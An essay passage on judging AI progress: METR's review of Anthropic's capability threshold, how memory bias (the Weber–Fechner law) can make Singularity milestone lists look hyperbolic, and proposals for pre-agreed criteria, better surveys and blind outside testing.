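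Even after METR's report, people learned different things. Readers of Scripps News did not learn that the finding covered only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's own announcement was partly a forecast. Government could have helped by examining the evidence and giving its own verdict. Four days after the report, Mowshowitz was still urging Congress to ask for the unredacted version. He also pointed to the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

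Yudkowsky thought that people would stay quiet for fear of looking foolish. This part of the argument fits 2026 less well, because by then the heads of the leading AI companies were raising the alarm themselves. Listeners could still dismiss their warnings, since company heads may gain from making their products sound powerful. The company heads also disagreed about which threshold mattered, and their willingness to speak out doesn't settle that.

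### Whether memory makes the past seem to accelerate

Memory could also make change seem to accelerate when it does not. The Weber–Fechner law from psychology gives a more exact form of Modis's objection to his own milestones, that people remember recent events in more detail. The law holds that the smallest difference people notice is proportional to the size of what they are comparing. Someone who can just feel 2 grams added to 100 grams would need about 20 grams added to a kilogram to feel a difference.

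If the law applies to time, people tell events apart by the ratio of their ages, so each tenfold step into the past adds equally many milestones. The number of remembered milestones per year is then

rate = c/(T − t)

where t is the date of the events, T is the date when someone compiles the list, and c is a constant. This is the same formula as Korotayev's hyperbola. The excellent fit of that hyperbola is therefore no evidence against the objection, which predicts the same shape.

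Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, accepts that this effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but argues that the pattern in both lists comes mainly from a real acceleration in the evolution of complexity.

World population gives him some support. Its growth accelerated along a hyperbola for centuries, although it stopped doing so decades ago. Demographers estimate population from censuses and other records, not from lists of memorable events.

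The singular date offers another test. If memory were the whole explanation, the date should match the year the list was compiled. Modis was already using his list in 2002, but Korotayev's fit gives 2029. This is only weak evidence against the memory effect, because the last interval in the list is 45 years long and the date depends heavily on the latest entries. Lists compiled in other periods would be a stronger test. With a similar list compiled in 1900, memory alone would give a singular date near 1900, whereas a real hyperbola would still give a date in the 2020s.

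The same effect could mislead people about AI. Someone who remembers one important advance from the past month, one from the month before, one from the two months before that and one from the four months before that will feel that progress is accelerating. They could feel the same in any year, even if advances came at a steady rate.

### Replacing impressions with agreed criteria

A fire alarm works because people agree beforehand on what it means. A criterion for the Singularity could work the same way if people chose it before seeing the data and let outsiders judge whether it had been met.

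Better surveys would be a start. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, using neutral wording, letting people give any probability, and questioning managers or productivity researchers as well as staff. Redwood Research would like an outside organisation to put the same questions to staff at every AI company. METR also suggests taking AI tools away from randomly chosen people for a month and asking how much compensation they would want. In its survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep the tools, though the question was hypothetical.

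Direct tests could replace opinions about whether a model has reached a given level of capability. Anthropic asked staff whether a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher. The company could instead give the model and several new researchers the same month of assignments, and have outside graders mark the results without knowing who had produced them. It would have to set the pass mark before the test began.

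A speed threshold needs a measure, a baseline, a multiple and an acceptable margin of error. Anthropic's policy left the measure open, and the company decided for itself when it had met the threshold. Outside judges also need the freedom to publish. Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's review in May, but in November it could only redact confidential information.

To agree on a criterion for the knee, people would have to agree on how much change counts as noticeable, which is a matter of impression. An inflection point can be identified by a stricter rule, but one that includes a waiting period, such as five years in which no yearly gain exceeds the record. Outsiders could therefore date the inflection point only after the waiting period had passed.
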